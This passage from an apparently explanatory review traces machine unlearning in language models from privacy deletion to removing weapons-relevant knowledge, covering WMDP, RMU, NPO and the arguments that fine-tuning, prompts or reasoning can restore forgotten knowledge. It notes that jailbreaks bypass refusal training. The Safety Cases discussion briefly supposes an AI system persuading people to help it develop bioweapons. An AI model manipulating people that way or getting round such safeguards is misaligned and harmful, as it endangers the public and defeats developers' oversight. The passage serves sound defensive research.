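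*Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey published in between, in February 2024, describes the aim of unlearning as eliminating both the influence of unwanted data and the model abilities that result from it. This definition combines privacy researchers' concern with data and safety researchers' concern with abilities. However, removing the influence of some documents can leave an ability intact if other documents taught the model the same thing, as with a home address printed on several sites. The survey also calls for a more precise definition of what a model should forget, and for tests in which someone actively tries to recover the forgotten material. It concludes that further progress "will require updating the unlearning paradigm".

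### The reasons given for WMDP

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety's announcement describes 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The paper's May revision describes 3,668 questions and a method called RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text.

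Both the announcement and the paper begin with the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order called for an investigation of whether AI could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, although his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for national-security evaluations of AI models. Li and colleagues cited the order as an official statement of the problem, but gave their own reasons for choosing unlearning as a remedy.

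Weapons-relevant knowledge became a target partly because the existing tests of dangerous abilities were private and covered only a few routes to a weapon, so outside researchers could not use them to develop safeguards. Li and colleagues also found the existing safeguards inadequate. Attackers could bypass a model's refusal training, and if a developer filtered hazardous text out of the pretraining data, an attacker could put the information back by fine-tuning. They proposed "directly removing hazardous knowledge before model serving", so that even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge an attacker needs.

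Their objection to filtering seems to apply to unlearning too, since anyone who can teach a filtered model the missing facts can do the same to an unlearned one. Li and colleagues answered it by assuming that customers would fine-tune the model only through the provider's interface, and that the provider would then run the unlearning before anyone used the result. This does not work for open-weight models, which anyone can train further. Li and colleagues acknowledged that CUT did not prevent people from restoring hazardous knowledge in such models and left that problem to future work. Casper's demand that a model withstand fine-tuning suits open-weight models better, but Li and colleagues offered unlearning mainly as a safeguard for closed ones.

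### What WMDP took from privacy research

Li and colleagues credited Cao and Yang with the idea of unlearning and explained that it "originally gained traction as a response to privacy concerns". They kept the field's basic division into a forget set and a retain set. They compared their own method with three existing unlearning methods: SCRUB, SSD and the method of Yao and colleagues.

Li and colleagues stated their goal as reducing a model's ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects while preserving its ability to answer harmless ones. For example, the model should no longer explain how to synthesise anthrax but should still explain how to culture yeast. They did not keep the retraining baseline, since it did not matter for this purpose whether a given paper in the training data had influenced the parameters.

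They described earlier methods as mostly erasing "specific samples or facts" rather than "entire domains". They also wrote that, "in contrast to unlearning for copyright or privacy", they did not let a method use the questions they would later test it on. Someone who wants a company to delete a record can usually point to it, but nobody can list everything that would help a person make a pathogen, so the method has to work from limited samples and affect related knowledge as well. Yao and colleagues had already required the same kind of generalisation for harmful prompts.

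Much of the knowledge that Li and colleagues targeted is dual-use, especially in cybersecurity, and removing it may harm defenders as much as attackers. They therefore suggested that a provider serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as security professionals and virology researchers. This plan departed further from the privacy work, because a person who had asked for their data to be deleted would not be satisfied if the company still ran a model trained on it. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

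### How much changed in 2024?

Experiments on removing weapons-relevant knowledge date from 2024, when WMDP appeared. The idea of making a model forget a dangerous ability was by then two and a half years old, and Casper had already applied it to bioweapons. WMDP added a public test and a method that brought models' biology and cybersecurity scores close to random guessing with a modest loss of general ability. The test let researchers compare methods for removing hazardous knowledge without access to a company's private evaluations.

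Safety became an additional aim of unlearning, and the older aims continued. In the same month as WMDP, *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) still presented unlearning as a way for language models to discard certain data for privacy, ethical and legal reasons. In April, *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to harmful output, particular knowledge and hallucinations, much as Yao and colleagues had, and described the concept as "not yet fully established". In January 2025, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, including Casper, 2025) still called privacy and data removal the primary focus of existing work. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists privacy, copyright and safety side by side.

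People who worked on AI safety adopted the new meaning sooner. *Safety Cases* (2024), published in March, examines how developers could justify claiming that their AI systems are safe. One argument it considers is that a system cannot develop bioweapons by itself if it lacks certain facts about them, which developers might remove by filtering the training data or by unlearning. Here the danger is the AI system itself, while Li and colleagues were concerned with malicious users. The paper rates the argument as moderately strong at best, partly because an AI system might persuade people to help it. By September, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) defined unlearning as an attempt to reduce a model's knowledge "in specific dangerous domains" and mentioned its origin in privacy law only in a footnote. It counted just two papers on unlearning among the companies' safety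 research.

### The interim international report

The new meaning reached governments within three months of WMDP's release. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2024), published on 17 May 2024, summarised research on AI risks and ways to reduce them. It followed the AI safety summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and was meant to inform a second summit in Seoul the week after publication. Over 30 nations and representatives from the European Union and the United Nations supported the report, according to the UK government's press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024).

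Under the heading "Removing hazardous capabilities", the report tells officials that developers might be able to use unlearning to remove dangerous abilities from a model. It explains that researchers first proposed the technique to protect privacy and copyright. Casper was one of the report's many writers, and like his post, it cautions that the methods may not be robust. The report has no legal force and does not require developers to unlearn anything.

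## Which methods carried over, and how do they work?

Privacy researchers and safety researchers mostly change a trained language model in the same way. They fine-tune it to lower the sum of two losses:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters. The forget loss falls as the model does worse on the forget set, while the retain loss rises as the model does worse on the retain set or drifts from its earlier behavior there. The constant α sets how strongly training protects the abilities to be kept. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) fits most training-based methods into this form, sometimes with an extra penalty for moving the parameters far from their original values.

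The formula is the same whatever the developer's reason for wanting the model to forget. The same program would run on a forget set of one patient's records or a thousand virology papers. The methods differ mainly in how they define the forget loss.

### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with a minus sign in front:

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

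The symbol π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to the text *y* after the prompt *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over the forget set. Training normally moves the parameters down the slope, or gradient, of the loss, so researchers call the reversed procedure gradient ascent. Training lowered the loss on the forget set, and researchers hope that raising it again will roughly undo the training. Jang and colleagues applied gradient ascent to private strings, and Yao and colleagues applied it to harmful answers. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) still describes gradient ascent as one of the most widely adopted unlearning methods.

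Gradient ascent severely damages a model if it runs for too long. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains why with a simple classifier. In ordinary training, the push on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that answer. At *p* = 0.99 the push has a hundredth of its full strength, so training slows down as it succeeds. Gradient ascent applies the same push in the opposite direction. The push is weak on text the model has memorized and reaches full strength once *p* is near zero, when the model has already forgotten the text. From then on, every step moves the parameters by about the same amount, and the model's other abilities deteriorate.

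Zhang and colleagues called this "catastrophic collapse" and measured it on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors. Llama 2 7B's general ability soon dropped to zero. Forget quality, which compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors, rose briefly and then fell because the model forgot more than retraining would have made it forget. On the two-author task, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. A developer could stop at the peak, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when it occurs. Finding it also requires a retrained model for comparison, and developers use unlearning to avoid retraining.

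### Gradient difference and the KL penalty

Both of the usual repairs add a retain loss and leave the forget loss unchanged. Gradient difference adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set, so the model keeps training on that set while it unlearns the forget set. The KL penalty instead adds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions on retain-set text and those of a frozen copy of the original model. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match.

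The KL penalty and gradient difference can push a model in different directions. Suppose a retain-set passage has "Paris" at a point where the original model gives "London" a probability of 60% and "Paris" 30%. The KL penalty holds both probabilities where they are, whereas gradient difference raises the probability of "Paris".

Researchers combined these parts in different ways. Yao and colleagues combined gradient ascent with the KL penalty and a term that trained the model to give uninformative answers to the harmful prompts. In 2023, Chen and Yang used four terms, one of which rewarded the model for moving its predictions on the forget set away from the original model's. Zhang and colleagues advised against this reward because models produced gibberish when their predictions moved very far, but wrote fluent sentences with the wrong facts when the shift was moderate.

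A retain loss slows the collapse but does not prevent it. The gradient-ascent loss has no minimum, so the combined loss can keep falling as long as the gradient-ascent term falls faster than the retain loss rises. Zhang and colleagues showed this on synthetic data with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, where they could compare every method with a retrained classifier. Gradient ascent soon closely matched the retrained classifier on the forget set but kept drifting away from it on the retain set, with or without a retain loss.

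### Negative Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues found their alternative in alignment research. Developers who want a chatbot to give better answers often use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, people have marked one answer as better. DPO makes the better answer more likely than it was in the original model, and the worse answer less likely. A forget set contains only answers that the developer does not want, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the better answer from the formula and kept the rest. They called the result Negative Preference Optimization (NPO):

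$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The fraction divides the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the original model, π<sub>ref</sub>. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The developer chooses the constant β.

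Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this one has a floor. With β = 0.1 it starts at about 13.9 (20 times the natural logarithm of 2) and can never go below zero. The difference also shows in the updates. For each example, NPO pushes the parameters in the same direction as gradient ascent does, but multiplies the push by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

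At the start the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. If the answer's probability then falls by a factor of ten billion and β = 0.1, the fraction raised to the power β is 0.1, and the weight is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. Gradient ascent has no such weight and would still apply the full gradient.

| Fall in the answer's probability | Weight in NPO, β = 0.1 | Weight in NPO, β = 1 | Gradient ascent |
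|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 times | 0.67 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 10 billion times | 0.18 | about 0 | 1 |
| 10 billion × 10 billion times | 0.02 | about 0 | 1 |

An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so making a 50-token answer ten billion times less likely only requires making each token about 1.6 times less likely. NPO weights each example separately, so it pushes less on answers the model has already lost while still pushing on the others. A larger β makes the push fade sooner. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

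Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple two-way classifier, gradient ascent moves the parameters away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Taking ten times as many steps moves the parameters about ten times as far under gradient ascent, whereas each tenfold increase adds roughly the same distance under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples have little in common with one another, and it does not cover language models. Zhang and colleagues thought that some drift was probably unavoidable in a method that tries to reverse training.

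The results on TOFU agreed with the theory. With ten authors to forget, only versions of NPO reached a forget quality above TOFU's threshold of 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set did so while keeping most of the model's general ability. This combination still worked for forgetting 180 of the 200 authors when Zhang and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 12.

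The retain loss also helped with forgetting. On the 20-author task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and general ability, although a weight of 5 made forget quality worse again. Zhang and colleagues guessed that the model learns from the retain set to keep answering in the usual form, while NPO removes the particular facts. The model then replies with a fluent sentence containing the wrong name, much like a model that had never read about the author.

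They contrasted this with methods that train a model to say "I don't know", which also made it claim ignorance on common-sense questions. They wrote that such replies might be acceptable to someone who only wants to stop undesirable output, but not to someone who wants the model to behave like a retrained one. Their introduction mentions both the GDPR and biological weapons, but their standard was the retraining baseline.

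### RMU step by step

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts NPO, which "operates in output space", with RMU, which changes the model's internal activations. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each of which turns the token's activations into new ones for the next layer. When the text is hazardous, RMU corrupts the activations partway up the stack, so the later layers receive no usable input.

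1. The developer copies the model and freezes the copy, so that its parameters never change.
2. The developer picks a layer, ℓ, and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each activation in it. Scaling this list of numbers to length one gives the vector **u**. Multiplying **u** by a constant, *c*, gives the target, which stays the same throughout.
3. The program runs a hazardous passage through the model in training. For every token, it computes the squared distance between the activations at layer ℓ and the target. The average is the forget loss.
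4. It runs a harmless passage through both the model in training and the frozen copy. The average squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ is the retain loss.
5. It multiplies the retain loss by α, adds the forget loss, and adjusts the parameters of layer ℓ and the two layers before it to lower the total.

As formulas, with *M* for a model's activations at layer ℓ, *t* for a token, and *L<sub>f</sub>* and *L<sub>r</sub>* for the lengths of the two passages:

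$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert^2\right] \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert^2\right]$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations. If **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and *c* is 300, the target is (180, 240). A token with activations (3, 4) is 295 away from the target, so it contributes 295², or 87,025, to the forget loss. Training moves the token's activations towards the target, so they grow to many times their normal size.

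Li and colleagues tried training for between 150 and 500 batches. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated between the two subjects. They adjusted only the multilayer perceptron in each layer, where they thought models store knowledge, and left everything above layer ℓ unchanged. They set ℓ to 7 in two of their models and 15 in the third.

CUT, the method in the first release of WMDP, pushed the model's activations towards a "novice-like direction". Li and colleagues then found in an experiment that CUT worked because it made the activations larger, regardless of their direction. So RMU replaced the novice direction with a random one of the same size, and it did equally well.

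*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates RMU's effect on the later layers with a model that should forget that an invented person's father was a florist and their mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations of all the tokens in these sentences to the same target, the later layers receive identical activations for both parents, so the model has to give the same answer for both, or none.

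The result depends on *c*, which has no single good value. Li and colleagues used 6.5 for one model and 300 for the other two. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) attributes this difficulty to the size of the activations, which varies with the text and the layer. It also argues mathematically that steering activations this way lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the resulting adaptive version, which sets *c* according to the size of the activations on the forget text.

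Other researchers changed the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tries a variant that adds random noise to each token's original activations, so the activations no longer all move to one point. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU's random direction is not selective. Its own method also uses a random direction, a list of plus and minus ones, but pushes hardest on the activations that matter most for the forget text.

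### What RMU inherited and what was new

RMU's forget and retain sets, two-part loss, and fine-tuning of a finished model all come from privacy research. Like the KL penalty, its retain loss keeps the model close to a frozen copy on harmless text, but it compares the two models' activations, while the KL penalty compares their predictions.

RMU's forget loss was new to unlearning. Earlier methods lowered the probability of particular text or raised the probability of a substitute, while RMU's loss doesn't depend on which word comes next. Li and colleagues credited the idea to other fields. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) had edited individual facts in a network, and others had steered models by adding vectors to their activations.

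Li and colleagues also chose the retain set differently from privacy researchers, who normally include the examples most like the forgotten ones. They had collected general biology papers and ordinary programming material for the retain set, but RMU worked better when that set had little in common with the forget set, because training on similar text restored what the model had just lost. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of encyclopedia articles. As a result, RMU had no examples distinguishing hazardous biology from ordinary virology, and the model lost much of both.

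RMU can also remove knowledge of subjects that aren't dangerous. Li and colleagues used it on economics, law and physics, with openly licensed textbooks as forget sets. Unlearning physics greatly lowered the model's scores in college and high-school physics but changed its mathematics scores only slightly.

### Methods crossing in both directions

Li and colleagues first tested the older methods on WMDP as baselines for RMU. Two of the three, SCRUB and SSD (Selective Synaptic Dampening), came from image classification. SCRUB alternates between moving a copy of the model away from the original's predictions on the forget set and moving it back towards them on the retain set. SSD shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the retain set. The third was the gradient-ascent method of Yao and colleagues.

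Li and colleagues replaced the image losses with text losses and tried many settings, but all three methods damaged general ability much more than RMU did and lowered the hazardous scores less. They suggested that SCRUB may have failed partly because they did not have most of the relevant training examples, and earlier work had found that it performs poorly without them.

RMU later moved in the opposite direction, from removing hazardous knowledge to deleting data. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers seldom ran their methods outside the benchmark they had built them for, and gave RMU, "introduced only for WMDP", as an example. They responded with a shared code library, which covered TOFU and MUSE when they released it in March 2025, and they added WMDP and RMU afterwards. The library contains nine methods, including gradient ascent, gradient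 difference, NPO and RMU, so a researcher can run NPO on hazardous text and RMU on invented authors with much the same code.

Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU and gave each of them 27 attempts to find good settings. These are some of the scores, from 0 to 1:

| Model or method | Forgetting | Privacy | General ability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
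| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so it is low if any one of them is low. A higher forgetting score means that the model shows less knowledge of the forgotten authors. The retrained model scores only 0.31, so a method that scores far above that has erased more than retraining would. Gradient difference erased far more, and its privacy score was close to zero because a membership inference attack could easily distinguish its model from the retrained one.

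RMU came second, despite a large loss of general ability. It did far better than NPO on privacy, even though Zhang and colleagues had tried to make NPO imitate retraining, which Li and colleagues had not attempted with RMU. The ranking is fragile, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based on forgetting and general ability, without considering privacy, and they report that combining the scores differently produces a very different order.

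The privacy scores are also less dependable than the others. When Dorna and colleagues separately checked 12 unlearning measures, membership inference was good at detecting whether a model had trained on the forgotten authors. But storing an unlearned model's parameters at lower precision often changed the membership inference results, even though it gives the model no new information.

RMU has become a standard baseline on WMDP. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports that its method scores lower than RMU on hazardous questions and slightly higher on general knowledge. One of the two models in that comparison was Phi-1.5, which Maini and colleagues had also used for TOFU.

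### What did not carry over

Sharding, the basis of SISA, already required too much computation to be practical for language models, and it is even less suited to removing hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues worked on three models that other organisations had already trained and published, so they had no shards to retrain. Even a developer that had sharded its data would need to know which shards to retrain. Xu and colleagues observe that an unlearning request for a language model need not identify any training data, because a fact or an ability may come from unknown records.

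The first obstacle to applying formal guarantees to large language models was the size of the calculation. The proofs behind certified removal and similar methods rely on Newton's method, which uses a table called the Hessian. It has one entry for every pair of parameters, showing how the slope of the loss with respect to one changes as the other changes. Zhang and colleagues call the Hessian "intractable for LLMs". For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries.

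Even if certified removal took less computation, it could not guarantee that a model had lost hazardous knowledge. It covers only records that someone has identified, and Li and colleagues could identify only a sample of the documents on their subject. The model could have learned the same techniques from the other documents, just as it could learn a home address from any of several sites that print it.

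## How did the target change from particular data to a capability?

Suppose a novelist asks an AI developer to make its language model forget her, and the developer also wants the model to lose the knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. The same program could do both, but the two goals differ in almost every other way.

| | Forget Marta Lind | Lose knowledge useful for a biological weapon |
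|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Lind herself | The developer or a government, for the sake of possible victims |
| What they identify | Documents and facts about one person | A subject, whose limits experts have to draw |
| What the forget set stands for | Little beyond itself | Every other text that teaches the same things |
| Who might try to undo the result | Someone curious about Lind, or an attacker checking whether her data was in the training set | Someone who wants a weapon and has reason to keep trying |

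Bogen and colleagues point out that a deletion request may have nothing to do with what a model says. Lind may only want the company to stop using her data. But the weapons request concerns only what the model can tell a user, whichever documents it learned from. Bogen and colleagues add that a developer can remove a document from the training data, but not a general pattern the model has learned across many documents, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule.

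When they built WMDP, Li and colleagues had to decide where hazardous knowledge began. They sorted biology into three levels: general biology, which they wanted models to keep; expert-level virology, which they tested and tried to remove; and knowledge of weapons themselves, which they did not want to publish questions about. They reasoned that a model without expert virology would also lack much of what a weapon requires. Their forget set for biology consisted of published papers, a proxy for expert virology, which was itself a proxy for knowledge of weapons.

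### Forgetting too much and too little

Suppose Lind is a crime novelist who grew up in Malmö. If forgetting her leaves the model unable to name any other crime novelist from Malmö, the unlearning has done damage, because those novelists did not ask to be forgotten and their readers still want information about them. This is why TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, also tests a model on the authors it was supposed to remember.

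The weapons request fails if the model forgets only the sample documents. A model that can't repeat the papers in the forget set but can still explain the same techniques in other words is as useful to an attacker as before. Li and colleagues described their aim as "unlearning an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples". Their method depends on the model losing related knowledge, which is a side effect to prevent in Lind's case.

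Li and colleagues checked for this spread with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, so the loss had reached beyond the published test. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the private questions came from the same writing process as the public ones and the forget set consisted of papers that the question writers had used. The loss also spread too far, into introductory virology.

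Privacy requires some generalisation too. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training sets in which each example to be deleted had near-copies, such as slightly altered images or paraphrased questions and answers. When they deleted the original but left the copies, most methods failed to remove everything the original had taught the model. On images, even retraining without the original failed. The researchers concluded that these methods do not meet the field's definition of unlearning, which is to remove a sample's whole influence.

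That conclusion is debatable, since what remains after retraining comes from the copies. Still, if Lind wants the model to forget an interview with her, her request has to cover any paraphrases of it but nothing beyond facts about her, while the weapons request has no such natural limit.

### Can a model rebuild what it has lost?

Barez and colleagues made this difference central to their review of unlearning for AI safety. They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge, sometimes from different subjects. Particular records, such as Lind's interview, are the easiest targets to trace to training data. Facts that recur in many documents are harder to trace, knowledge whose danger depends on the context is harder still, and capabilities are the hardest. Barez and colleagues therefore called privacy and legal compliance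 the "most viable application" of unlearning.

Their main argument against relying on unlearning to control capabilities has three steps:

1. A developer can remove only the pieces of knowledge that someone has recognised as hazardous.
2. The harmful capability also depends on harmless pieces, which the model needs for ordinary work.
3. A model that reasons well may combine the harmless pieces and work out the missing ones.

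A model might lose its knowledge of a type of software attack but still understand programming well enough to devise the attack again. Barez and colleagues also suggested that removal could make a model less safe, because a model that no longer understands a security flaw may fail to notice it in code it writes.

The review contains no new experiments. It cites experiments to support its claim that a little more training can bring back forgotten knowledge, but it supports the claim about rebuilding mostly with hypothetical examples. The experiments closest to this second claim concern facts about people.

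Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. If a model forgets that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child but still knows that Xavier Ross is her husband and Wyatt's father, anyone can work out the forgotten fact. They tested whether four unlearning methods could make four models forget a single relationship so thoroughly that nobody could deduce it. The methods either left enough facts for the deduction or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts. The methods did better on the larger models, although one might expect larger models to be better at reconstructing forgotten facts.

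*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the idea with Harry Potter facts on two much newer models. A model that forgets that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know who their parents are, which implies the same fact. For each of 100 target facts, the researchers searched the model for chains of other facts that implied it. They then compared three forget sets. The results below are for Negative Preference Optimization with a retain loss. "Chains broken" is 0 if the model is as sure of the supporting facts as before, and 1 if every chain has lost a link. "Nearby facts" is the share of related questions that the model answers as it did before.

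| Forget set | Gemma 4 31B: chains broken | Gemma 4 31B: nearby facts | Qwen3.5 27B: chains broken | Qwen3.5 27B: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 0.196 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Targets and just enough supporting facts to cut every chain found | 0.583 | 0.844 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

The third forget set worked well on Qwen but only moderately on Gemma. It also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, and a subject like virology contains far more than 200 facts.

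These experiments support the second step of the argument by Barez and colleagues. Harmless facts can be enough to recover a forgotten one, and removing those facts damages what the model should keep. The experiments are weaker evidence for the third step. Both measure whether the supporting facts are still in the model, without requiring it to draw the conclusion itself. Family trees also follow simple rules, so a single missing link is easy to fill. Making a pathogen takes many steps and practical skill, which might be much harder to reconstruct, and neither experiment tested anything like it.

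Privacy may be the more workable use of unlearning, since it is easier to say what Lind wants removed than what a weapon requires. But the early failures on TOFU showed that the removal itself is still difficult. Barez and colleagues also noted that the law treats deletion as a yes-or-no matter, while existing checks give only probabilities.

### Where harmless knowledge ends

A rule from school chemistry shows why the second step is so hard to avoid. Crushed chalk fizzes faster in vinegar than a lump of the same weight, because more of its surface touches the acid. The same rule about reaction rates matters to bakers, to engineers who prevent dust explosions, and to anyone trying to make an explosive. It is one of the many things a bomb-maker needs to know, but removing it from a model would make the model worse at homework, and the bomb-maker could still read it in any textbook. No choice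 of forget set can separate these uses, because they all depend on the same rule.

Whether a model should share more specialised knowledge may depend on who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of a virus human antibodies recognise. It could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. Unlearning takes place before anyone asks, so it has to treat both people alike. Wybitul proposed that AI companies refuse such questions by default and answer people who prove their identity or hold a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimated that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. Nobody had tried the system when Wybitul proposed it.

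Li and colleagues had suggested giving approved users a separate model. Wybitul thought separate models would resist attack well, because the public one would lack the restricted knowledge, but would be impractical if a company needed dozens of versions for different subjects.

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, tested whether unlearning could separate harmful from harmless uses of the same concept. They collected 2,583 pairs of answers, one harmful and one harmless, on 68 concepts such as cybersecurity and disinformation. They trained models on both kinds of answer, then used four methods to unlearn the harmful ones, with the harmless ones as the retain set. In the smallest model, gradient ascent with a retain loss cut the overlap between the model's answers and the harmful reference answers from 0.68 to 0.12. But the overlap with the harmless reference answers also fell, from 0.70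 to 0.09, even though the model was still training on them.

Across all the methods, the models separated the two uses much less well than a model trained only on the harmless answers. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious topics such as bioterrorism. Their results therefore show how hard it is to separate harmful and harmless uses of everyday concepts, but do not measure the loss of rare expertise. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty to shared vocabulary and reasoning, which cause changes aimed at hazardous tasks to spread through parameters the model also uses for harmless science.

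### Putting knowledge back through the prompt

Language models can learn from the text a user gives them, which researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that a user can therefore restore forgotten knowledge without changing the model's parameters, even if the unlearning was perfect. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer makes the model forget tigers completely. If a user then writes that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" and "striped" too, and the model would no longer understand zebras.

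This holds even for exact unlearning, because a model that had never read about tigers could learn about them from the same prompt, so a better unlearning algorithm would not help. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also need filters on what users ask and what models answer. They expected filters to have limits too, partly because whether a question is dangerous depends on its context. An attacker may also learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

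Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments, and they explicitly excluded unlearning for privacy. Their argument applies only weakly to Lind's request, because a user who pastes Lind's biography into the prompt gets back only what the user already had. In the weapons case, the user might supply a missing piece and get an answer that combines it with the rest of the model's knowledge of biology. That answer could contain much more than the user could work out alone.

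### Raising the cost for unskilled users

The tiger example works because a single sentence can supply the missing knowledge. To restore expert virology, a user would have to find the right papers, judge which ones mattered and notice when the model's answers were wrong. A novice can't easily do this, and novices are the people a chatbot could help most. Li and colleagues worried that AI would lower the barriers to entry and lead to more attempted attacks. They presented unlearning as one safeguard among several, including screening orders for synthetic DNA. On this view, unlearning is worthwhile if it makes an attack substantially harder for people with little training, even if it doesn't stop a trained virologist.

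How much unlearning hinders an attacker depends on what help the model was providing. Li and colleagues wrote that some of the biology in WMDP was mostly knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. An attacker could replace such facts with a few searches. Unlearning would matter more if it stopped the model from helping to work out why an experiment had failed. Troubleshooting of this kind is closer to a capability than to a fact, and multiple-choice questions don't test it directly.

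One skilled person can also remove the obstacle for everyone else. Li and colleagues described this in cybersecurity, where an expert may need years to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, but people with much less skill can then use the packaged code. Someone who restored the lost knowledge to an open-weight model could publish the result in the same way. The argument that unlearning makes misuse harder is therefore stronger for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

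The argument does not apply to Lind's request. If she asked the developer to delete her home address, she would not accept being told that it was now harder for beginners to get.

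## How did the test of success change?

Researchers can disagree about whether the same unlearning method worked because they have different aims. Those concerned with privacy compare the resulting model with one that never trained on the deleted data. If the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge, the usual test is whether the model's accuracy on questions about that knowledge falls to the level of random guessing. TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, became a common test of unlearning for privacy, and WMDP, which tests weapons-relevant knowledge, became a common test of removing hazardous knowledge. They appeared two months apart in early 2024.

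### The truth ratio

Maini and colleagues wanted to detect knowledge that a model still has after it stops giving the original answer. For each question about an invented author, they had GPT-4 reword the correct answer and write five false answers of the same shape. If the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in, the reworded truth is historical fiction and one of the false answers is romance. They then calculated the truth ratio:

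$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\hat{a} \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over the five false answers } \hat{a}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

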